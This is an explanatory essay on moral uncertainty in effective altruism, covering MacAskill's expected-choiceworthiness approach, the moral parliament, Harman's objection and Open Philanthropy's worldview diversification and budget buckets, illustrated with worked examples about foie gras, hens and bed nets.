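# Moral uncertainty in effective altruism: worldview diversification and cause prioritization

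## What is moral uncertainty, and what were people advised to do about it?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with a significant part of their money or working lives, and then to do it. In the podcast episode *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill traced the movement to three groups: the charity evaluator GiveWell, the online community LessWrong, and Giving What We Can, which he founded with Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, to encourage people to donate at least 10% of their income. MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has advised people since 2011 on careers that do good. Much of the movement's thinking goes into cause prioritization, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or AI risk,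 to decide where money or work does the most good. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker with billions of dollars to give, makes the same comparisons when it divides its budget.

Facts alone don't settle these comparisons. Someone could know exactly how many hens a campaign will free from cages and how many children a shipment of bed nets will save, and still not know how much a hen's suffering counts beside a child's life. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. It matters a great deal for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority (or, in its "strong" form, the dominant one), because the case for longtermism relies on the disputed claim that bringing happy people into existence makes the world better.

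The fullest treatment is *Moral Uncertainty* by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), which grew partly out of MacAskill's 2014 doctoral thesis at Oxford. They counted only one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with the topic at length. Catholic theologians had argued for centuries over what to do when religious authorities disagreed, but secular moral philosophers mostly picked a view and reasoned from it.

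### From a favourite theory to a weighted sum

A restaurant order is enough to show how the proposed answers differ. In 80,000 Hours' *Moral uncertainty*, an article for the general reader, a diner can have foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She has a 55% credence that animal welfare has no moral significance and a 45% credence that it does, in which case eating the foie gras is deeply wrong. (A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim or a moral view.)

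The simplest rule, called "my favourite theory", is to act on whichever moral view you find most probable and ignore the rest. The diner is 55% confident that animals don't matter, so under this rule she should act as if they don't, and either dish will do. That looks wrong, because she loses nothing by ordering the risotto and avoids a 45% chance of doing something terrible.

MacAskill and colleagues regard this fault as fixable. Two defenders of the rule, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, fixed it by letting the second-favourite theory break ties. The deeper problem is that the rule depends on how one counts theories. If the diner notices that her 55% covers two slightly different views, that only human beings count (30%) and that only rational beings count (25%), her favourite theory becomes the animal-welfare view, at 45%. The rule now forbids foie gras, although nothing about the dinner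 has changed. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories are the same theory if one is certain they will never differ on what to do. But that definition can divide a person's credence among many theories, each with a very small share. In one of the book's cases, someone is 98% sure of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse-off count for more, but splits that 98% evenly among 98 versions of it. She gives 2% to utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory, so following the rule means doing what she is 98% sure is wrong.

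One could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible, whichever theories permit it. This solves the counting problem but still ignores how much is at stake.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness brings in the stakes. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a given moral view, and the rule is to weight each view's figure by one's credence in that view, add up, and choose the option with the highest sum:

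EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T) is the credence in a theory T, and CW(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The restaurant example doesn't specify the stakes, so suppose foie gras scores −100 if animals count and everything else scores 0. The expected choiceworthiness of foie gras is then 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × (−100) = −45, and that of the risotto is 0, so she should order the risotto.

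The rule matters when there is also a reason to choose the foie gras. Suppose it tastes slightly better, so that it scores +1 if animals don't count and still −100 overall if they do. The "my favourite theory" approach now requires foie gras. But the weighted sum for foie gras is 0.55 − 45 = −44.45, so the risotto still wins, and would do so until her credence in the animal-welfare view fell to about 1%.

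MacAskill and colleagues defend this approach to morality mainly by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where expected value is the standard tool. Even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, we can still assign them probabilities, as we can in mathematics. A person who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues also describe a woman who wonders whether chickens are persons and can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

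The rule can also recommend an option that is wrong on every view. In another of the book's cases, a doctor, Susan, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the whole vial to one patient would restore the woman to 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee to 100, while splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts fully. Giving everything to either patient therefore has an expected value of 50. Splitting the drug has an expected value of 73.5, so the rule recommends it, even though it is slightly wrong on both views, achieving 49 instead of 50 on the first and 98 instead of 100 on the second. I suspect the book is right that most people would want Susan to split it.

 

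### When the views share no scale

This arithmetic assumes that the +1 and the −100 are on the same scale. Putting the stakes under two moral views on one scale is called an intertheoretic comparison, and it is the hardest part of the subject. In the dinner example, the two views agree about human pleasure and differ only on whether animals also count, so the natural answer, as MacAskill suggested to Wiblin and Harris, is to hold the human part fixed and change as little as possible. But a person who comes to rank animals equally with humans might have raised her estimate of animals or lowered her estimate of humans. If she lowered her estimate of humans, every figure on the animal-welfare view could shrink, say a hundredfold. Foie gras would then score 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10, and she should order it.

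Other pairs of views have no natural exchange rate. Utilitarians add up welfare, while prioritarians give extra weight to the worse-off. MacAskill and colleagues try to match the two at the value of saving one more life, using a square root for the prioritarian weighting. Saving a sixteen-year-old who will live nine more years is worth 9 utilitarian units and 1 prioritarian unit. Saving a sixty-four-year-old who will live the same nine years is also worth 9 utilitarian units but only about half a prioritarian unit, so the exchange rate nearly doubles. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that the two views may well be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists.

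Another worry is fanaticism. If the diner has a one-in-a-million credence in a view on which lying is infinitely wrong, multiplying that credence by the infinite wrongness still gives an infinite result, so the diner is forbidden to lie even to save a hundred lives.

For incommensurable views, the book proposes variance normalization, which subtracts each view's average score and divides by its standard deviation so that every view has the same spread of value across the options. This is meant to give equally credible views "equal say". An earlier proposal, by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, equalized each view's best and worst options instead, which gives strange results. Suppose someone has a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people in agony. If the best and worst options are drawn from all possible choices, Lockhart's method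 makes one lie as bad as that outcome, so she must not lie even to a murderer at the door.

Variance normalization applies to the dinner if the two views are incommensurable. Mussels, added to the menu as a third option, taste nearly as good as the foie gras (+0.9 if animals don't count) and are a much smaller wrong if animals do count (−10). After rescaling, foie gras, mussels and risotto score about 0.82, 0.59 and −1.41 on the first view, and −1.41, 0.59 and 0.82 on the second. Weighted by 55% and 45%, the scores are −0.19, 0.59 and −0.41, so she should have the mussels. With only foie gras and risotto on the menu, rescaling removes the difference in stakes between the views entirely, so she should follow the 55% view and have the foie gras.

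That dependence on the menu is a drawback. If the risotto, which she wasn't going to order, is removed, the answer changes from mussels to foie gras. This happens because the spread is measured only across the options at hand. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer this "narrow" version because nobody could survey all conceivable options, but they are unsure how serious the resulting inconsistency is. They also reserve the method for incommensurable views. The two dinner views arguably share a scale, so under these rules the diner would go back to the weighted sum and order the risotto.

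The moral parliament avoids common scales. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) credit the idea to Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, who suggested it in 2006, developed it with Ord and sketched it in public in 2009. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. In the version that Newberry and Ord favour, the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the belief in a lottery gives even a majority a reason to compromise.

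At the restaurant, 55 delegates want foie gras and 45 want risotto. Without a deal, the lottery gives the 55 an expected value of 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and the 45 an expected value of 0.55 × (−100) = −55. Mussels would give them 0.9 and −10 respectively. Both sides gain, so they agree on mussels without having to compare one side's units with the other's.

| Method | Two dishes, equally tasty | Two dishes, foie gras slightly tastier | Mussels added |
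|---|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Either | Foie gras | Foie gras |
| Maximizing expected choiceworthiness | Risotto | Risotto | Risotto |
| Variance normalization | Risotto | Foie gras | Mussels |
| Moral parliament | Risotto | Foie gras, unless delegates trade votes across decisions | Mussels |

The parliament has defects too. With three views of equal weight, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no clear winner. Delegates could resolve such cycles by bargaining over a lifetime's decisions together, but Newberry and Ord concede that nobody could work out what they would agree to.

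### What 80,000 Hours told its readers

MacAskill presented the idea to the public well before the book came out, in a short January 2012 post for 80,000 Hours called *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*. He compared moral risks to speeding round blind corners, which one shouldn't do even though one will probably hit nobody. He concluded that one ought not to kill animals for food, have an abortion "for reasons of convenience", or spend money on luxuries that could go to fighting extreme poverty. In each case, he argued that the act is probably fine but might be gravely wrong, and that there is no reason of similar weight to do it.

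The argument depends mostly on its last premise. In the restaurant example, the premise is true because the dishes are stipulated to taste the same. It is much harder to accept for abortion, where the alternative is months of pregnancy and perhaps years of raising a child, and the post offers no argument for it.

By January 2018 the advice had become broader. In a conversation with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill advised listeners, chiefly those with utilitarian sympathies, to do as much good as possible without violating anyone's rights. He reasoned that opponents of utilitarianism consider rights violations extremely serious, while violating rights seldom does much good in practice, even by utilitarian standards. He also favored giving away spare money, because most non-utilitarian views permit either giving or keeping it, whereas on a utilitarian view keeping it is wrong.

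MacAskill also told listeners to focus on the very long-run future, even if they doubted that creating happy people is good, because so many people might live then. He asked them to take seriously the chance that they were badly wrong, as Aristotle was when he defended slavery despite having thought hard about ethics. He therefore urged more research in moral philosophy and a preference for keeping humanity's options open. This would end in what he calls the "long reflection", when the risk of extinction is close to zero and people spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is of value before they settle the stars or commit civilization to any one course.

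A few years later, in its article that discusses foie gras, 80,000 Hours rejected the favourite-theory approach but endorsed no formula in its place, and it left out the earlier verdicts on meat, abortion and luxuries. It advised readers to consider a range of perspectives and do what seems best "on balance", and usually to avoid an act that is extremely wrong according to at least one plausible perspective. It said that people who favour consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, should still avoid serious rights violations, and that people who reject it should put more effort into doing enormous amounts of good.

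One piece of the advice is stronger than the rest. 80,000 Hours wrote that "merely putting some weight" on the total view of population ethics, on which adding happy lives makes the world better, means that one should act as if longtermism is correct. Although the article left open how to handle moral uncertainty, this claim implicitly relies on maximizing expected choiceworthiness, on a scale where the total view has vast stakes. It doesn't follow in a moral parliament, where delegates for a view with 20% of the seats can bargain for some concessions but can't dictate everything. The choice of scale matters just as much. MacAskill and colleagues compare the total view with average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its average welfare. The total view decides almost every real question about population if one assumes that the two views agree about stakes in a world with a single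 person, but the average view does if one assumes that they agree in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people.

MacAskill (2019) had already argued, in the journal article *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, that philosophers had so far drawn the practical implications of moral uncertainty "too simplistically". This criticism applies equally to his 2012 post of the same title.

His first reason is that moral issues interact. Vegetarianism looks like the safe choice only if one considers animals alone. On GiveWell's figures at the time, donating about $3,200 did as much good as saving a life in a poor country, and MacAskill calculated that the extra cost of a strict vegetarian diet would reach that sum over 40 years at $1.53 a week. Someone who also gives some credence to a strong duty to donate therefore has moral reasons both for and against vegetarianism. He also notes that anyone who enjoys meat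 and sees no moral reason against it has a prudential reason to eat it, so the case in which one dish is better on some views and worse on none "will almost never apply".

The second reason is that there are several defensible ways to compare stakes across moral theories, and they can support opposite conclusions, as the hundredfold change of scale did in the restaurant example. If someone spreads their credence over the rival scales, the scale with the highest stakes will tend to determine the result. MacAskill found that plausible up to a point, but worried that it leads back to fanaticism when the credence in the high-stakes scale is very small.

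### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Elizabeth Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, thinks that advice on how to act under moral uncertainty rests on a mistake. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), she argues that moral credences don't help to determine what a person ought to do, given her state of mind. If they do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. People who do what they ought to do, in this sense, are blameless, but Harman holds that people who do terrible things out of sincere conviction are not.

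Harman's best example is Bob, who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught his son. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has 10% credence in the view that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong is grave enough, the weighted sum favors breaking his promise. Harman thinks Bob should obviously teach her, and that she could rightly resent him if he refused. Under Harman's alternative, "Actualism", what people ought to do usually depends on the moral truth and their beliefs about the facts, regardless of their moral beliefs.

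MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse; Hitler would be to blame however sure he was. But they say that someone who has done her best to weigh the evidence and arguments, and still failed to find the answer, has done all that anyone can expect of her, even if it would have been better to get it right. This defence works well for Susan and her vial but less well for Bob. How well it works for him depends on whether the credences that count are the ones he has or the ones the evidence supports, which the book leaves open. If they are the ones the evidence supports, Bob's 10% is probably unjustified, and the method no longer tells him to let his daughter down. If they are the ones he has, the method still tells him to do so, and Harman's objection stands.

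Actualism is awkward too, because it doesn't help the diner choose while she is uncertain. On this view, she should order the risotto if animals matter and may order either dish if they don't, regardless of her 45% credence.

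## Why did Open Philanthropy spread its money across worldviews?

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who plan to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes. By late 2016 it was funding work on farm animals, pandemics, criminal justice and AI. Karnofsky explained why it didn't focus on a single cause in *Worldview Diversification*, a blog post of 13 December 2016.

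Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a group of "highly debatable (and perhaps impossible to evaluate)" beliefs that make one kind of giving look better than the others. Doubt about which worldview to act on combines doubts about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. Two donors might both accept total utilitarianism and think the far future matters most. One pays for work to prevent global catastrophes. The other pays for measurable improvements today because she thinks nobody can predict how a grant will affect the far future. They agree about morality but hold different worldviews in Karnofsky's sense. Philosophers of moral uncertainty usually set such cases aside. MacAskill's Oxford thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), assumes for most of its argument that the decision-maker knows all the facts.

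Worldviews are hard to count because the category is so broad. (The "my favourite theory" rule has the same problem.) In Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), Robert Wiblin asked why people living in the 22nd and 23rd centuries shouldn't count as separate worldviews, each with a claim on the budget. Karnofsky agreed that the concept is "very fuzzy". He said he draws the lines partly by practicality and partly by where he feels torn, and he doesn't feel torn between the 25th century and the 26th.

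### The case for picking one

Karnofsky began with the argument against his own policy of spreading the money. GiveWell estimated that malaria nets prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns pressing food companies to give up eggs from caged hens spare over 200 hens per dollar. If the campaigns make two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one hen-year for a cent. So if a hen-year counts as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets, and if hens don't count at all, the campaigns do no good. Someone who values a human year 100 times as much as a hen-year should still find the campaigns 100 times better. The two causes do about equal good per dollar only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years.

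Assigning probabilities to how much chickens matter doesn't produce a balanced split of funding either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a chicken counts a tenth as much as a human, and otherwise it counts for nothing. A year of a hen's life then has an expected weight of 1% of a human year, and the campaigns still come out ahead by a factor of 100. A foundation has no obvious reason to play safe, because achieving nothing doesn't bankrupt it, whereas an investor's losses might. Open Philanthropy aims to be risk neutral, which means caring only about the expected amount of good.

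The hen figure was probably too high, though. In *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms*, Bollard (2016) estimated that company pledges would spare 125 million hens a year from cages. He multiplied this by five, assuming that campaigners had brought the pledges forward by five years, and divided by the roughly $2.5 million they had spent. The result is 250 hen-years outside cages per dollar, or 38 if one adds Open Philanthropy's own first payments and the cost of earlier investigations and a 2008 ballot measure. If Karnofsky took his figure from there, he counted the time twice when he multiplied by two years per hen.

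Later estimates are mostly lower. Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* also covers pledges about chickens raised for meat. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* puts that charity's work holding companies to their cage-free pledges at roughly 11 hens per dollar. The charity's own deliberately conservative estimate, in *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns*, is about two hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. At two hens per dollar, Karnofsky's method gives one hen-year per dollar, and the ratio falls from 10,000 to 100. Anyone who thinks a human year is worth 100 hen-years would then be indifferent between the causes. That view is within the range he considered, so a rough tie is less of a coincidence than it seemed from his numbers.

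### Ten worldviews and one budget

Karnofsky's case for spreading the money needs two conditions. One is strong uncertainty, in the sense that several worldviews might each turn out to be the best guide if one thought about them more carefully. The other is diminishing returns. He guessed that in a field like farm animal welfare or AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year would pay for the best opportunities, and that ten times as much money would then do only about twice as much good. (Cash transfers to poor people are an exception, since there are so many people to give to.)

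Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a standard sum of money does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Spreading ten such sums evenly gives 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting all ten into the best worldview only doubles its 5 units to 10. Spreading the money therefore does more good, even though everyone agrees which worldview is best.

The result depends heavily on the 5. If the best worldview is *k* times as good as the others, spreading gives *k* + 9 and concentrating gives 2*k*, so spreading wins only when *k* is below 9:

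| Best worldview compared with each of the others | All the money on the best | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as good | 10 | 14 |
| 9 times as good | 18 | 18 |
| 100 times as good | 200 | 109 |
| 10,000 times as good | 20,000 | 10,009 |

Karnofsky conceded the point, writing that a gap of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. An even spread is not the best plan when *k* is 5 either, though Karnofsky never claimed that the shares should be equal. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, at small sums as well as large ones, the best plan puts about 53% into the favorite and yields 15.7 units.

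He also considered what happens if the estimates are wrong. Suppose one unknown worldview of the ten is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even spread is sure to fund the valuable one and gives at least 1,008 units, while concentrating on the apparent best gives an expected 208. This apparently much stronger argument for spreading depends entirely on the assumption that each worldview has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000. That assumption gives the favorite an expected value of 104 per standard sum and each of the others about 101, so the fivefold gap almost disappears.

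*Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a formal treatment on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that without diminishing returns, a donor who maximizes expected value puts everything into the cause that looks best on average, however shaky the estimate. A donor who wants to limit the worst possible mistake does split the money. But one commenter objected that a sufficiently cautious donor would rather help one of two people for certain, chosen by coin toss, than take a 60% chance of helping both, even though both people would prefer the gamble. Karnofsky also wanted Open Philanthropy to be risk neutral, so he couldn't use caution to justify spreading its money.

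### Why a factor of 10,000 might not settle it

By this arithmetic, a gap as wide as the one Karnofsky found between helping hens and distributing bed nets favors concentrating the money. He avoided that conclusion by not taking such ratios at face value. He tends to think the plausible worldviews are "in the same ballpark" of expected value, and he said the uncertainty behind this view is hard to model but probably resembles cluster thinking.

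He had explained that term two and a half years earlier, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker puts a best guess on every question into a single model and accepts its conclusion. A cluster thinker uses several models and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to hold up after more information and thought.

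Karnofsky compares two charities, one that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to improve the odds of colonizing space. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, once to allow for optimistic evidence and once for doubts about the organization. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This leaves the vaccine charity with a quarter of its original score and the space charity with 1/8,000 of its own. The space charity still wins if its original score was more than 2,000 times as high, which is likely when the score includes everyone who might ever live on other planets. The cluster thinker treats that calculation as one weak point in favor of space, and decides based on expert opinion and the better track record of charities like the vaccine one. For her, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global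 poverty carries no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

The main defence is that long calculations are fragile. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) has ten steps, and he gives each a probability of 50% to 80%. If the true probability of any one step is 1 in 100,000, the case fails. Karnofsky also asked readers to imagine being drunk and calculating that jumping from a height has a high expected value. A sensible person in that state would distrust the calculation, rather than cut the answer by 90% and check whether it was still positive.

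Some of the best objections to cluster thinking are in the comments on the GiveWell post. Wiblin imagined that the space charity already gets the maximum score for scale, 5 out of 5, and still loses. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, but the score stays at 5 and the decision doesn't change. He concluded that cluster thinking may fail less often, but that its failures will come where the stakes are highest. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might rationally leave the decision unchanged. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, wanted a rule under which an uncertain chance of causing a nuclear meltdown can outweigh several firm considerations about rudeness and company policy.

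Cluster thinking applies better to the space charity than to the hens. Karnofsky considered the estimates for both nets and hens reasonable, though far from precise, so most of the doubt must be about how much a hen matters. By his ten-worldview arithmetic, an even spread does better only if that doubt reduces a factor of 10,000 to below 9. He offered no calculation of this reduction, and cluster thinking probably doesn't allow one. The reduction rests on a judgment that arguments of this kind shouldn't move all the money, and readers who don't share that judgment have little reason to accept the expected-value case for spreading the money.

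### A deal made in ignorance

Karnofsky also had an argument that doesn't depend on ratios. He doubted that expected value was always the right way to compare worldviews, because some may be incommensurable, in which case the 5 and the 1 in his example have no common unit. So he pictured worldviews as people with different values who negotiate before any of them knows how much money each will have. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more than the others will spend some of it on everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns.

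With ten people and the same returns as before, a person who gets the whole fortune and keeps to the deal achieves 1 unit of what she values instead of 2. But her chance of getting the fortune is only one in ten, so without the deal she can expect 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units, assuming that the losers have nothing and that nobody else funds her causes. With the deal, she gets 1 unit whoever wins. Everyone should therefore sign, and they can decide this without working out how many hens are worth a person.

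The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that his version differs. Rawls hid people's values and wealth from them, while Karnofsky hid only their wealth.

The argument works best for conflicts over values. If two donors disagree only about whether food companies will keep their pledges, one of them is wrong, and fairness does not seem to entitle that donor to half the budget. Worldviews also include factual beliefs and methods, so the deal covers only part of the disagreement Karnofsky used it to settle.

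### How much came from Oxford?

The veil-of-ignorance deal resembles the bargaining in a moral parliament, but Karnofsky didn't cite that model. He cited MacAskill's thesis once but didn't apply any of its methods. The citation is in a footnote to a sentence where he said that explicit frameworks exist for uncertainty between incommensurate moral systems, and that Open Philanthropy had "significant uncertainty" about how useful they were and how to use them.

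Cluster thinking has other roots. In the GiveWell post, Karnofsky said he was not claiming originality and listed people with similar ideas, including Beckstead and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock but not MacAskill or Ord. In the same post, he defended supporting several causes at once, even when the assumptions behind them contradict each other, so the policy is older than the 2016 argument for it.

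The two groups were certainly in contact. Beckstead and Owen Cotton-Barratt commented on the cluster thinking post within a week, and MacAskill had thanked them that February for comments on his thesis. Ideas may well have passed between the two groups in conversation, but the documents don't show that Open Philanthropy borrowed a method.

In some cases the two approaches agree. Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, should split the drug because half a vial does nearly as much good as a whole one, which is a small-scale version of Karnofsky's diminishing-returns argument. The approaches disagree when one view claims enormous stakes. In *The train to crazy town*, Chappell (2026) recommends worldview diversification over maximizing expected choiceworthiness because giving each credible view its own resources stops one of them from dominating the rest. Alexander Berger, who later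 became Open Philanthropy's chief executive, was less concerned about having a theory. He said "I just trust philosophy a little bit less" about the missing philosophical justification, in an interview with Wiblin quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*.

### Practical reasons, and who should copy them

The rest of Karnofsky's reasons would appeal even to a foundation with few moral doubts. One is option value. Hiring good staff and building up a field takes years, so if Open Philanthropy changed its mind in 2026 about which worldview was best, it would be glad to have people already working on the relevant causes. Such a change was plausible, since he had recently changed his own mind on three important questions. Keeping these options open also doesn't require much money. He thought most of the benefit came from having one full-time person on a cause, with one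 to three others who knew enough to give feedback.

Open Philanthropy also wanted to be useful to other donors. Experience in several causes would let it advise anyone with broadly similar values, not only people who shared its best guess. Karnofsky also hoped that a range of causes would help Open Philanthropy recruit and make its motives easier for journalists to understand.

Funding several causes should also make Open Philanthropy's track record easier to judge. The foundation often makes grants that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly. If each of ten causes has an independent 10% chance of a big success, there is a 65% chance of at least one, so a complete failure would be some evidence about the foundation's judgment. Karnofsky admitted that the benefit is limited, because the bets are few and all rest on the same people's reasoning.

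The policy suits large funders who can transform several fields. He did not think it made sense for an individual giving "$100 or even $100,000 per year". That follows because gifts of that size rarely push a cause into diminishing returns. He also didn't recommend it to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy could spread its money across worldviews while giving up very little, because it had enough for every grant that met its standards. Funding hen welfare didn't yet mean spending less on bed nets or AI. Staff funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Where they could, they roughly compared grants with cash transfers. They accepted "reasonably strong" proposals in the most promising or neglected causes but looked for "very strong" ones in others. Karnofsky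 had no detailed framework for dividing the money once causes had to compete for it.

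## How are the shares decided, and is the method sound?

In a January 2018 update for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky tentatively proposed dividing the money into "buckets", each following the standards of one worldview. A malaria grant would compete with other grants from its own bucket, but not with a campaign for hens. Previously, the foundation had aimed to use one benchmark across all causes. It would make a grant if the grant seemed better than the last dollar the foundation would ever spend, and otherwise save the money.

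Karnofsky thought three worldviews mattered most. Longtermists judge a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-run future for civilization. The other two are "near-termist", which might mean counting only the good that people could in principle observe within about fifty years. The animal-inclusive version gives at least 1% of a human's moral weight to most of the fish, birds and mammals that grants can help, and the human-centric version effectively gives them none. He expected longtermists to want much the same grants however much moral weight they gave animals, so he didn't divide them in the same way.

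People might hold the human-centric view because they distrust numerical guesses about moral weight, or because they think humans have special obligations to one another. As he understood it, the view doesn't depend on denying that chickens are conscious. He thought nobody had the evidence to be confident that they aren't, and he would have used ordinary probabilities to handle doubt about whether they are.

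### Chickens per human, or humans per chicken

Karnofsky's first objection to a single measure was that the answer can depend on the unit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a human is worth 100 chickens and a 50% chance that a human is worth 1,000,000.

| Unit | If a human is worth 100 chickens | If a human is worth 1,000,000 chickens | Average | Implied chickens per human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
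| One human | Chicken = 0.01 | Chicken = 0.000001 | Chicken ≈ 0.005 | About 200 |
| One chicken | Human = 100 | Human = 1,000,000 | Human = 500,050 | About 500,000 |

The gap between the two weights is large enough to decide where the money goes. In one of Karnofsky's hypothetical cases, $500 improves either one year of human life or 500,000 years of chicken life. Helping chickens does 2,500 times as much good if one human counts as much as 200 chickens, but the two options are almost exactly tied if one human counts as much as 500,050.

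Neither calculation contains a mistake. Using human units assumes that a human matters equally on both views, so total value is higher on the view that gives chickens more weight, and that view dominates the average. Using chicken units assumes that a chicken matters equally on both, so the view that ranks humans higher dominates. Karnofsky, who gave a similar example, found human units more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing them, and he referred readers to chapter 4 of MacAskill's thesis. MacAskill's advice about the diner and the foie gras is to hold the value of human pleasure fixed, which amounts to using human units.

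Karnofsky also thought a single measure would treat some people's doubts unfairly. An expected value based on explicit guesses about moral weight can't show whether someone is right to reject such guesses.

Karnofsky also worried about missing rare opportunities. Suppose that, in the same hypothetical case, $1 million could treat a rare disease and improve 2 million years of human life. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant. Yet if a chicken counts for 0.5% of a human, spending the money on chickens would do more than twice as much good, so a funder using a single measure would reject the treatment. Karnofsky saw "a strong intuitive case" for funding it anyway.

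### What sets the size of a bucket

The simplest alternative is to give every worldview the same amount. Karnofsky called this "blunt and unprincipled" but found it a useful starting point, and he listed four factors that should change the split.

One factor is credence, which Karnofsky suggested measuring as the probability that one would endorse a worldview after long reflection. Another is the total value at stake. Suppose worldview A has 80% credence and worldview B has 20%, but B's best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if B is right as A's would if A is right. The expected value is then 200 for B and 0.8 for A. B would get a fifth of the money if it were divided by credence, but nearly all of it if it were divided by expected value. Karnofsky expected to compromise between the two but didn't say where. The third factor is fairness agreements, the deals that people holding the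 different worldviews would have made behind a veil of ignorance.

The last factor is practical need. Karnofsky wanted at least $50 million a year for scientific research and the same for policy work, partly to attract good advisers and staff. He also wanted about 10% of all available capital to go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on exotic or speculative claims. Longtermist buckets would probably get at least 50%. He expected farm animals to get a substantial share but gave no figure.

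The 10% didn't come from a credence in any worldview. Karnofsky wrote that he still had no "highly satisfying articulation" of why this giving mattered, although the other board members shared his intuition that it did. Less than 1% seemed clearly too little to him and more than 50% clearly too much, at least while other grants seemed likely to do far more good.

Karnofsky turned this 10% into a budget by dividing it into two halves, one to be given steadily as 5% of each year's total and the other to be spent whenever GiveWell thought best. GiveWell chose a pace close to the fastest on offer, which would have used up the flexible half in five years. Open Philanthropy then subtracted its other GiveWell-related grants, checked that the change from the previous year wasn't too large, and rounded the result to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities in 2017.

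For the larger division, interested staff would each write down their preferred shares and discuss their differences, perhaps with a spreadsheet showing the median answers. The funders of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would make the final decision.

### A deal about extinction

Fairness agreements are the most original part of the plan. In Karnofsky's example, a longtermist and a near-termist agree that the longtermist will get more money if the risk of permanent civilizational collapse in the next 100 years turns out to be above one level, and the near-termist will get more if it is below another.

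He gave no numbers, so suppose the longtermist and the near-termist each start with half of a $100 million budget, and both think high and low risk equally likely. By the longtermist's standards, $1 million does 3 units of good if the risk is high and 1 unit if it is low. By the near-termist's standards, it does 1 unit either way. They agree that the longtermist will get $65 million if the risk is high and $30 million if it is low. The longtermist can then expect 0.5 × 65 × 3 + 0.5 × 30 × 1 = 112.5 units, compared with 100 under an even split. The near-termist can expect 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 70 = 52.5 units, compared with 50. Both gain by their own standards, without having to compare their units with each other's.

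Under a fairness agreement, the foundation follows a deal like this even though nobody made it. It asks what the two sides would have agreed to before anyone had studied the risk, then divides the money on those terms, given what it now believes about the risk. If the risk looks high, the near-termist gets $35 million instead of $50 million.

But they could have signed many different deals, and fairness alone doesn't determine which one. In this example, any amount between $50 million and $100 million for the longtermist in the high-risk case is part of some deal that benefits both. The foundation also has to guess what people would have expected before they looked.

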